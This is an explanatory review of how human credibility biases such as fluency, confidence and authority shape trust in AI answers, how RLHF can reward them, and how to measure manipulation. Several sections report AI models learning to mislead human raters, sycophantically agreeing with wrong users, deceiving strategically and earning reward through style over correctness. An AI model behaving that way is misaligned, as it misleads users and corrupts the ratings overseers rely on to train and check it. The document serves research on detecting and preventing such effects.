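# How AI systems can exploit human cognitive biases to seem credible: measurement and prevention

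## How people judge credibility and how AI models learn from their judgments

A credibility cue is a feature of an answer, or of its source, that makes people believe the answer more, whether or not it is correct. Examples include clear prose, a confident tone, an expert's name and agreement with what the reader already thinks. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can add these cues to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. Sometimes a person has told the model to be convincing. In other cases, the model uses the cues without being asked, because developers trained it on human approval and people approved of the cues. Psychologists have studied credibility cues since at least the 1950s. Research on how AI systems may exploit them is much newer and draws heavily on that work.

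In one experiment, advisers' confidence led people to accept wrong answers. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked students to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each student then got a suggestion from a fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and could revise the estimate. Some advisers named a ten-pound range with about 95% confidence and others with about 30%. Some were right on all five photographs and others wrong on all five. When the students got no feedback, they moved on average 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% towards a hesitant one's. Whether the adviser was right made no detectable difference (77% for accurate advisers, 79% for inaccurate ones).

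In another condition, Sah and colleagues charged students one lottery ticket per photograph for feedback on the adviser. A photograph could earn at most two tickets, so students had some reason not to check. They bought feedback about 22% of the time, averaging 0.63 purchases out of a possible five when the adviser was confident and 1.58 when the adviser was hesitant. A confident tone therefore led students to give the advice more weight and check it less.

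Credibility cues also often track knowledge, at least among humans. People who know a subject tend to talk about it more easily and with more assurance. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach argued that people learn from experience to associate easy processing with truth. After a learning phase that reversed the usual correlation, participants rated easily processed statements as less true. On this view, it is sensible to rely on a credibility cue as long as the correlation behind it holds.

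### Five cues and the experiments behind them

People tend to take fluency, the ease with which they read and understand a text, as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" in different colours on a white screen. Red and blue were easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue were harder. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read.

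The effect of colour contrast on whether people believe a statement was small, a standardised difference of about 0.13, and may not exist. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies modelled on a colour-contrast experiment. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but they believed them no more than the others. A meta-analysis that pooled these two studies with the published ones also suggested that the colour effect is weaker than psychologists had thought. The evidence is stronger for repetition, which makes a statement easier to process by making it familiar and has an effect of about half a standard deviation. Legibility is also a poor proxy for the fluency of a chatbot's prose, which comes from word choice and organisation.

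The standard experiment on expressed confidence uses stock-pickers. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) describes how the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone had college students compare advisers who estimated the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. The advisers called the same number of stocks correctly, but one was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, and a majority thought that adviser was more knowledgeable.

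Later work found a limit to this. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed that an error in testimony damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney then had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, and concluded that people assume confidence is a valid cue only until they see evidence of calibration, meaning how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy. The weight-guessing experiment reconciles the two sets of findings. Confidence helped advisers when nobody could see their track record, but when feedback was free, students gave their lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong.

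People don't all interpret confidence the same way. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is highly certain.

Authority bias is the tendency to believe a claim more because its source seems expert or official. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had Yale students read four short articles and attributed the same text to different sources. For example, some booklets attributed an article on whether an atomic submarine could be built to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others attributed it to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. About 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for Pravda. The net rate of opinion change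 (shifts towards the article's position minus shifts away) was 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students learned the same amount of factual content from both.

Four weeks later, the gap in agreement between trusted and distrusted sources had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Hovland and Weiss suggested this happened because people stop connecting what they read with where they read it. Follow-up experiments over the next two decades mostly reproduced the fall but not the rise. The main analysis also included only the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

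The same data also provide slight evidence of another cue, agreement with prior belief. Among students reading a trusted source, 71.7% of those who already agreed with the article's position thought the facts justified its conclusion, compared with 50.0% of those who disagreed or had no view. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) later provided the classic demonstration in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They showed 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment two purported studies of whether it deters crime, one supporting each side. Both groups found the study that fitted their own view more convincing and rated its methods as better. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept what fits one's existing beliefs.

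Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives the two camps apart, but this finding has held up less well. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) reported that people do move from a moderate to a more extreme position, but infrequently. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues, and polarization was generally stronger among people who already held extreme views. The biased rating is what matters for the credibility of AI answers, because readers who rate evidence more highly when it supports their view will do the same with an AI's answer, whether or not their opinion changes.

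The fifth cue is the mere presence of an explanation. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to use a library copying machine and asked to go first. Some requests gave no reason, some gave a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and some gave an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the favour was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the favour was large, 24% agreed with the empty reason, the same share as without a reason, and 42% agreed with the real one.

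Popular accounts usually report the first set of numbers and omit the second. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman pooled the data for small and large favours. The empty reason raised compliance by 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, which is compatible with no effect. The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, had already failed to reproduce the result in a partial replication. People at Folkes's copying machines complied less with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", so they were almost certainly listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is surely true but a much weaker claim than the one most readers took from the original study.

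The copier study also measured whether people granted favours, whereas the worry about AI concerns what people believe. A closer match is an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made bad psychological explanations seem better. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* recounts that the bad explanations merely restated what they were meant to explain, and that both lay volunteers and neuroscience students recognised this flaw unless the explanation mentioned the brain. Experts with doctorates seemed to be unaffected. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg and colleagues, 2015) later found among 322 participants that longer explanations were also more satisfying, so length may account for part of the effect. Across 60 experiments, the neuroscience effect is mild, and it is stronger on how satisfied people feel than on how convincing they find the explanation.

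The evidence for the five cues is uneven. Source and confidence have the clearest experimental support here. Agreement with prior belief has good support as a bias in how people rate evidence, but the most famous demonstrations for legibility and empty reasons are shaky.

### Vigilance, and a hypothesis about what AI does to it

People are not gullible in general. Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed in 2010 that humans have mechanisms of epistemic vigilance, which run alongside comprehension and monitor incoming information for reasons to doubt it. According to Maynard's summary in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026), these mechanisms respond to the source's competence, intentions and past reliability, to hesitation, hedging and misplaced confidence in the message, and to how well the content fits what the listener already knows. Some of this sensitivity may be innate, but people learn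 much of it, as they learned to discount advertising. In Maynard's reading, the system is lopsided because listeners provisionally accept a claim unless they find a reason to doubt it.

Maynard then hypothesises that an LLM's fluency, helpfulness and lack of a sales commission are "honest non-signals", meaning that the traits are genuine but carry less information than they would in a person. In a human adviser, they would be evidence of reliability, because speaking fluently on a hard subject takes knowledge and helping a stranger takes effort. An LLM produces the same traits with almost no effort. Advertisers can also boast with little effort, but everyone knows this, whereas a well-organised page of technical prose still looks as if it took knowledge and effort to write.

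This is a proposal, and Maynard says plainly that direct tests remain to be done. The paper sets aside deliberate manipulation, meaning persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, and considers systems that their makers designed to be useful. It also lists conditions under which the effect should shrink:

- someone has warned the user that the system may be unreliable;
- the user knows the stakes are high and deliberates;
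- the user repeatedly sees the system's errors;
- the user knows the subject well;
- the user is comparing the answer with other sources.

The core of the argument looks sound. If a model's prose is equally polished when it is right and when it is wrong, polish cannot help anyone tell the two apart. This is true even of a model that is right most of the time. Trusting such a model's answers is usually reasonable, which makes its errors hard to spot.

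Two parts of this account are less secure. Maynard counts fluency effects among the robust, replicated findings, which is fair for repetition but doubtful for colour contrast. And if people learn what fluency means, they can relearn it, as Unkelbach's participants did within a single experiment. But those participants had a learning phase that exposed them to the new correlation between fluency and truth, and a chatbot user who never finds out which answers were wrong has no equivalent.

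Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, since they use AI more and trust their own ability to catch mistakes. The older studies give this little support, since the people who marked down extreme confidence were reflective thinkers, and those who seemed to resist the irrelevant neuroscience were experts. Neither experiment involved AI, so the question is still open.

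### How a model learns from ratings

An LLM gets its fluency from its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. A later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In its standard form it goes like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
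2. A rater, a person whose judgments developers use to train or evaluate the model, says which answer is better. Developers collect many such comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score *r*. Developers fit the scores so that the predicted probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).
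4. Developers adjust the LLM so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

None of these steps directly uses ground truth, the correct answer known independently of what the rater or user thinks. The correct answer affects the steps only to the extent that raters recognise it.

An example with invented numbers shows why a modest bias among raters can matter. Suppose raters choose a polished wrong answer over a plain right one 60% of the time. The formula in step 3 then gives the wrong answer a score about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. Suppose also that the LLM began equally likely to give either answer and that the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1. The best policy under that objective multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(0.41/0.1), or roughly 58, so the model gives it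 about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, and a reward model has to generalise over many prompts instead of storing a verdict on each. But generalising may make the bias worse, because polish and agreement are much easier to detect across subjects than correctness.

*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review of the psychology of chatbot use, argues that raters tend to prefer agreeable, fluent and confident answers, so RLHF rewards those qualities and produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. How far this is true has to be tested with rating data and training experiments. The review overstates its case when it describes the training objective as user satisfaction rather than factual accuracy, because developers can instruct raters to reward accuracy and, for some tasks, can use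 a program instead of a rater to check the answer, for instance by running the code. The argument is strongest where no such check exists and the rater cannot easily tell what is true.

### Raters and users

People's biases therefore enter at two points, first when raters' judgments shape the model and again when users act on its answers. One person can be both rater and user, as when a developer trains on the thumbs-up a user gave during an ordinary chat, but an error in rating an answer has different consequences from an error in relying on it.

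A user's bias affects what that user believes or does. The same review describes an operations manager who drafts emails in Hebrew, has an LLM translate them into Thai, and sends them to colleagues in Thailand without a reliable way to check the translations. The translations may all have been fine, but the manager has stopped asking whether they are. The review adds that users often start with a conclusion they want to reach, phrase their questions to suit it, and stop when they get a coherent answer. On that account, a user's confirmation bias can shape the answer before the user judges it.

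A rater's bias enters the training signal and can alter what the model says to everyone. Hiring more raters reduces the effect of individual errors, such as those caused by fatigue or misreading a question, because they tend to cancel in a large sample. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the raters share, such as finding confident answers more credible, and the reward model learns that bias more precisely as it gets more data.

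The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, calls this problem "systematic human error" in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*. The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, invites researchers to work on it. The agenda describes people rating the outputs of a model that knows more about the task than they do. Developers use these ratings to align the model, that is, to make it behave as people intend. The raters may have help from other AI systems, but those are also less expert than the model. Someone could in theory establish how good an output is, though perhaps not at the time of rating. The ratings could be distorted by problems such as limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. AISI asks how developers could still train the model to produce outputs that are actually good.

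In AISI's example, a rater reading a program may be unable to tell whether it will run correctly, or at all. The rater is then in roughly the same position as the students who were swayed by confidence when they judged a stranger's weight without feedback. This problem will probably get worse as models improve, because raters can check a shrinking share of what the models produce. Alignment researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how to reward the right behaviour in tasks that people cannot judge efficiently.

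AISI's agenda leaves most of its questions open, including whether developers should give more weight to ratings made with more confidence, whether raters do better if they first discuss a case or question the model, and whether raters who have AI assistance ignore it or follow it slavishly. AISI also notes that people can judge the trustworthiness of human experts from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, even without expertise of their own, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. Such signals may exist, but if raters reward a surface feature, training can lead the model to produce it in every answer, and a signal that was informative before training may not be informative afterwards. AISI suggests looking for such signals with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings and so depend less on how the answer reads.

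## What counts as exploiting a bias and how to measure it

Philosophers and AI researchers have not settled what manipulation is, so it is unclear whether a model that makes every answer sound reliable is manipulating its readers. Measuring the effect on readers is easier, because an experiment can show how often people accept wrong answers and what makes them do so, even if nobody can say whether the model intended to mislead them.

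### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and sycophancy

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, except coercion, which works through threats or incentives that people cannot resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. It defines an AI output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to do this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making.

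That last condition matters a great deal for credibility cues. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that triggering a heuristic need not be manipulative. People accept most testimony from credible sources without deliberating, which is often reasonable because the cues they rely on often indicate knowledge. A cue starts to exploit a bias when it makes people believe an answer more in a setting where it no longer indicates whether the answer is right.

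True statements can have this effect too. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a sound argument is manipulation masked as rational persuasion when it uses technical terms the audience cannot follow. A reader who doesn't understand a page of correct biochemistry can judge it only by how expert it sounds. They concede that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

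Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) also treats deception as a type of manipulation, and *AI Deception* (2023) adds that the false beliefs must arise systematically, in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Manipulation can also occur without deception. For example, if flattery leads a user to accept a correct answer without checking it, the user has a true belief but a poor reason for holding it.

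Sycophancy is harder to place, because the word describes a tendency of the model, while the other terms describe kinds of influence. *AI Deception* lists it as a form of deception, while El-Sayed and colleagues list it among the features that help a model build trust and rapport. Neither label fits every case. When a model agrees with a user who is already wrong, it creates no new false belief, although it may strengthen the old one, which is why "reinforce" is useful in the definitions above. A model that agrees with everyone will be right whenever the user is, but it is still sycophantic because its answer would have changed if the user had held a different opinion.

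The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three rough groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. In an influential version of the bypassing account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits fluency well, since readers seldom notice that ease of reading is affecting their judgment.

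Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, and house-hunters can know that an estate agent baked cookies to make a home more appealing. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, influence would stop counting as manipulation once exposed, which would encourage regulators to train victims instead of restraining perpetrators. If a chatbot carried a notice explaining that its training rewarded a confident tone, the influence would be in the open, but the tone would still be uninformative.

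Robert Noggle's version of the trickery account avoids this problem. Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something barely relevant to the choice. Readers who judge a medical answer by its prose are making a mistake of attention, whether or not they notice. Noggle's more recent Mistake Account defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. He also tries to cover pressure by treating giving in to it as weakness of will, but the trickery part is enough for credibility cues.

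### Does a manipulator have to intend the effect?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require that the influence be intentional. The 2024 definition from El-Sayed and colleagues, including Susser, drops that requirement and is based only on an output's likely effects. This difference affects how to describe RLHF, because developers who want only helpful answers may still get a model that misleads.

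The best argument for requiring intent is that we cannot tell from words alone whether someone is manipulating. In an example from Klenk, who does not think intent is necessary, the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. The difference must lie in where the sentence came from, most obviously in the speaker's intention. People also expect moods, typefaces and the weather to affect their decisions without their noticing, but they do not expect someone to be steering them. Without an intent requirement, any accident that triggers a bias might count as manipulation.

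A defender of this view doesn't have to show that an AI system has a mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes up this definition to separate systems that manipulate by chance from those that do it systematically. One set of criteria that Carroll and colleagues review, inspired by criminal law, has four conditions:

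- the system had other actions available;
- it can observe whether the result occurs;
- it foresees that the action will cause the result;
- the result benefits the system.

The first condition is fairly easy to check. Foresight is harder to check because doing so requires access to the system's model of the world, and in an LLM any such model is implicit. A behavioural test may be more practical. If researchers change which tactics work and the system adapts to keep its influence, planning becomes a better explanation than chance. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* uses a similar idea for "strategic deception", in which a system can give true answers when it has reason to, but selectively gives false ones when they benefit it.

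The opposing view rejects a strict intent requirement and starts from how people manipulate each other. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to aim to get someone to do something and to be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan makes them feel guilty without consciously intending to, but her behaviour still seems manipulative. Young children are another difficult case for that requirement.

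Unlike Joan, software that runs A/B tests, showing visitors different versions of a web page, has no motives in the ordinary sense. Klenk considers a business owner who lets such software install whichever version sells most. That version may make a subscription very tedious to cancel. Nobody decided to trap the customers, but they are just as trapped as if somebody had. The software kept that design because it worked, so the result isn't an accident either. This seems to be the strongest argument that selection is enough, even without intention, because selection explains why the tactic is there, much as a person's intention would.

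Under Klenk's indifference criterion, an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons to the other person does not explain the choice of means. An "aim" can be a function as well as an intention. Under RLHF, a confident tone becomes more frequent if it raises the reward model's score. If it raised the score only because raters find confidence convincing, its function is to win approval, and the criterion applies. Clear structure may have won approval because it helped raters follow the argument, in which case the aim of revealing reasons at least partly explains its use.

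In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe the case that matters most here, in which a model trained for higher rewards gets better at convincing people that it is right even when it is wrong. They call this "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") and contrast it with earlier experiments in which researchers prompted a model to deceive people or trained it on signals designed to produce bad behaviour. If manipulation requires intent, only those earlier experiments could involve manipulation by the people running them.

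Klenk acknowledges that the indifference criterion might make every generative AI system manipulative, in which case the word would no longer separate good uses from bad ones. Klenk suggests comparing the system's actual output with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. A large difference would be a sign of indifference. There is no generally accepted way to produce the comparison text, but a plain version of the same answer is a reasonable start.

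Lawyers can also impute intent to an AI system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests basing this on the intentions of the system's designer or user, the product's purpose, or the system's foreseeable effects. It concedes that this becomes more complicated when a system acts autonomously, and that an AI would generally fail a criminal-law test that requires a guilty mind. If foreseeable effects are enough, the requirement is much weaker than the word "intent" suggests.

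Selection looks like the better standard for describing what RLHF does to a model, but it still requires evidence. Carroll and colleagues distinguish intent from incentive. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would increase its reward in training. They stress that the system may never act on the incentive, for instance because the training is too short or the data too limited. So to show that training selected for misleading answers, researchers need to compare the model before and after training and argue that the reward caused the change. Someone assigning blame also needs to know what the developers intended or could have foreseen, but this mostly does not matter to someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot.

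### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by the process of persuasion and harm caused by its outcome. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or ability to reason, and they attribute it only to manipulation. Outcome harm can follow from either rational or manipulative persuasion. For example, a chatbot might use good evidence to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder, which would be an outcome harm without a process harm. If a chatbot instead uses flattery to persuade a user to choose a sensible pension plan, the user has suffered a process harm even if the plan serves them well.

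Outcome harms depend heavily on circumstances. El-Sayed and colleagues note that advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. They recommend paying more attention to process, partly for this reason and partly because there is wide agreement that manipulation is wrong in itself, even if other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Shlomo Cohen disagrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He holds that manipulation is not even typically bad, because it includes many small kindnesses that smooth over social awkwardness. His definition is broader than El-Sayed's, so part of the dispute is about which acts count as manipulation.

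*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses separate proxies for process harm and outcome harm. The proxy for process harm is propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative techniques. The proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, or how much the model's messages change what people believe or do. In the paper's experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

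Propensity and efficacy scores will probably diverge. A model can constantly try guilt trips on people who ignore them, so a high propensity score doesn't show that anybody was affected. Another can change many minds with accurate facts and no manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change of belief may come from honest arguments, manipulative ones or both, so a high score on it doesn't show manipulation.

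Propensity is also a poor measure for some credibility cues. An evaluator or a language model can count fabricated experts, because they are objectionable wherever they appear. Counting fluent sentences is less informative, because nearly everything an LLM writes is fluent and most of it is harmless. To learn whether fluency misleads people, researchers need to know which answers were wrong and how people judged them.

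### Comparing acceptance with the truth

The simplest measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept as right. Wen and colleagues call it the false positive rate and report it alongside how often the answers are correct, how often people approve them, and how often people judge them incorrectly. Comparing two models' false acceptance rates can be misleading, because a better model may fail only on the hardest questions, where errors are difficult to spot. Wen and colleagues therefore compared false acceptance only on questions that both versions of their model got wrong.

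A false acceptance rate covers only wrong answers, so it has to be reported with the acceptance rate for right answers. Someone who rejects every answer would have a perfect false acceptance rate of zero but be no use as a judge.

Another measure is the gap between people's average confidence in a model's answers and the model's accuracy. If users think on average that an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and 60% of the answers are right, the gap is 20 percentage points. This gap is a good summary of whether people trust a system too much overall, but it doesn't measure whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who gives every answer from this model a 60% chance of being right has a gap of zero, even though they rate right and wrong answers the same.

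Confidence ratings also depend on how experimenters pay for them. In the programming task that Wen and colleagues used, a correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75% confidence. A wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator who thinks the chances are even would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues chose this scheme to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

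Neither measure isolates the effect of a single cue. To do that, researchers need to hold the content fixed, for example by writing the same answer in a plain and a polished style and randomly assigning readers to one version. Any difference in acceptance is then the effect of the style, since both versions are equally right or wrong. Hovland and Weiss did this for authority by putting different names on the same article. Expressed confidence is harder to isolate because changing it also changes some of the content. For example, "the bridge will hold" and "the bridge will probably hold" make different claims.

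### A worked example

Even a well-controlled experiment on style leaves open whether polish makes readers worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones or just more willing to accept answers in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two effects.

The theory supposes that each answer gives a reader some impression of correctness, which may be strong or weak. Right answers give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader accepts an answer if the impression passes a threshold. Let H be the acceptance rate for right answers and F the acceptance rate for wrong ones, so that F is the false acceptance rate. Then:

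d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions from right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. It is zero for a reader who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the reader accepts answers readily. Both formulas assume that the two sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread.

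Suppose people judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers written in a plain style, and the same 200 answers written in a polished style. The numbers are invented.

| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 40% | 60% |
| All answers accepted | 60% | 75% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 70% | 65% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.095 | 1.028 |
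| Criterion (c) | −0.294 | −0.767 |

For the plain style, d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095. Polish barely changes sensitivity (d′) but lowers the criterion (c) substantially, which means people are more willing to accept answers but about as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the 400 judgments were independent, the change in d′ would be well within sampling error, and the change in c would be more than three standard errors.

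Acceptance rose by 10 points for right answers and 20 points for wrong ones, but this difference doesn't by itself show that polish makes errors especially persuasive. If sensitivity had stayed at exactly 1.095 and only the threshold had moved, people would have accepted about 91% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones, which is almost the same result. Acceptance of right answers had less room to rise because people already accepted most of them.

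Accuracy fell because half of the answers were wrong. With these acceptance rates, polish would lead to more correct verdicts if more than two thirds of the answers were right. If 90% were right, the share of correct verdicts would rise from 78% to 85%, but the false acceptance rate would still rise from 40% to 60%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and believing a wrong drug dose is usually worse than double-checking a right one.

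A real loss of sensitivity can occur when a model learns to invent supporting evidence for its wrong answers. If people still accept 80 of the right answers but now accept 70 of the wrong ones, sensitivity drops to about 0.32. The criterion, c, also falls, to about −0.68, because the midpoint moves when wrong answers look better. Researchers should therefore report both numbers, since a low c alone doesn't show that readers have become careless.

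### Rising trust, and questions with no answer key

A rise in trust does not by itself show that a model is exploiting a bias, because the model may have improved. The plain-style readers described earlier accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the share of right answers rose from 50% to 87.5%, these readers would accept 75% of all answers instead of 60%. In the worked example, polished writing produced the same rise with no improvement in the model. A company that tracked only acceptance or thumbs-up ratings could not distinguish the two cases.

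All of these measures except the effect of a cue on acceptance need a ground truth. Researchers can't look one up for many of the questions people bring to chatbots, such as which party to vote for or whether to leave a job. They can instead randomly assign half of the participants to talk to a model that leans towards option A and the other half to one that leans towards option B. The two groups should differ only by chance beforehand, so a large difference between their final choices is an effect of the AI's lean.

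Suppose people are randomly assigned to an AI that favours A or one that favours B, and 62% of the first group choose A, compared with 48% of the second. Changing which option the AI favours has shifted the share choosing A by 14 points. This holds whichever option is better, and even if there is no fact about which is better. Adding a group that talks to no AI would show whether both versions move people or only one does.

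The design measures efficacy, so it cannot show on its own that the AI manipulated anyone. Both options may have good arguments, and participants may have responded sensibly to the ones they heard. Researchers could give additional groups the same arguments as a plain list, without the confident tone or friendly agreement. If the AI's lean then had much less effect, the presentation would account for the difference.

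## Evidence from rating data and training experiments

Training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people if raters reward credibility cues and adding a cue is easier than getting the answer right. Researchers have studied what raters reward by analysing large sets of existing ratings. They have also trained models and compared them before and after training to see what they learn from those rewards.

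### True quality, ratings and the reward model's estimate

Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward in RLHF:

- the true quality of an answer, such as whether a program works, which may take several experts with unlimited time to establish;
- the rating that a person gives the answer, usually in limited time;
- the reward model's estimate of that rating.

Training uses only the estimate, which can be wrong because the reward model learned imperfectly or because the raters made mistakes.

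Errors that only the reward model makes are fairly easy to catch. Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation model that earned high automatic scores with barely readable summaries. Answers that also fool people are more dangerous, but they are harder for a model to learn because the people who will judge the finished model take no part in its training. However, a reward model trained on human ratings has some of the same biases as people, so answers it scores highly may also persuade them.

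A small example with invented numbers shows why training might favour style. Suppose the reward model's estimate is

reward = correctness + 0.5 × style

so the raters behind it care twice as much about correctness as about style. Suppose also that raising correctness by 0.1 costs 4 units of effort and raising style by 0.1 costs 1, where "effort" stands for how much training has to change the model. Correctness then earns 0.1/4 = 0.025 of reward per unit of effort, and style earns 0.05/1 = 0.05, or twice as much. Eight units of effort could raise correctness by 0.2, for a reward of 0.2, or style by 0.8, for a reward of 0.4. Correctness would pay better only if raters gave style a weight below 0.25.

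Prose can only get so polished, and after that any further reward has to come from correctness. So in this example, approval rises without accuracy for a while, but not forever. The problem is worse if the model cannot do the task at all, because then style is the only thing it can improve.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model agree more with users who are wrong. They consider the best possible policy under the standard RLHF objective. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, the agreement rate changes by

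p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here p is the share of answers that agreed with the user before training. M₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, where r is an answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation (the inverse of the drift penalty's weight). M₀ is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Training increases agreement exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so training has few agreeing answers to amplify.

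Only the average rewards matter under weak optimisation, but a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the result under strong optimisation. For example, suppose every correction earns 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and 10% are charming enough to earn 3. Corrections earn more on average (0.5 against 0.3). If the model starts out agreeing half the time, its agreement rate falls slightly below 50% at β = 0.1 but rises to about 64% at β = 1. A developer who checked only the average rewards would miss this increase.

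Shapira and colleagues also show that raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without agreement getting a higher reward on average, because a reward model that fits the ratings averages their log-odds. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections, and prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine of them but only 1% of the time against the tenth. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, so corrections get a slightly higher reward on average.

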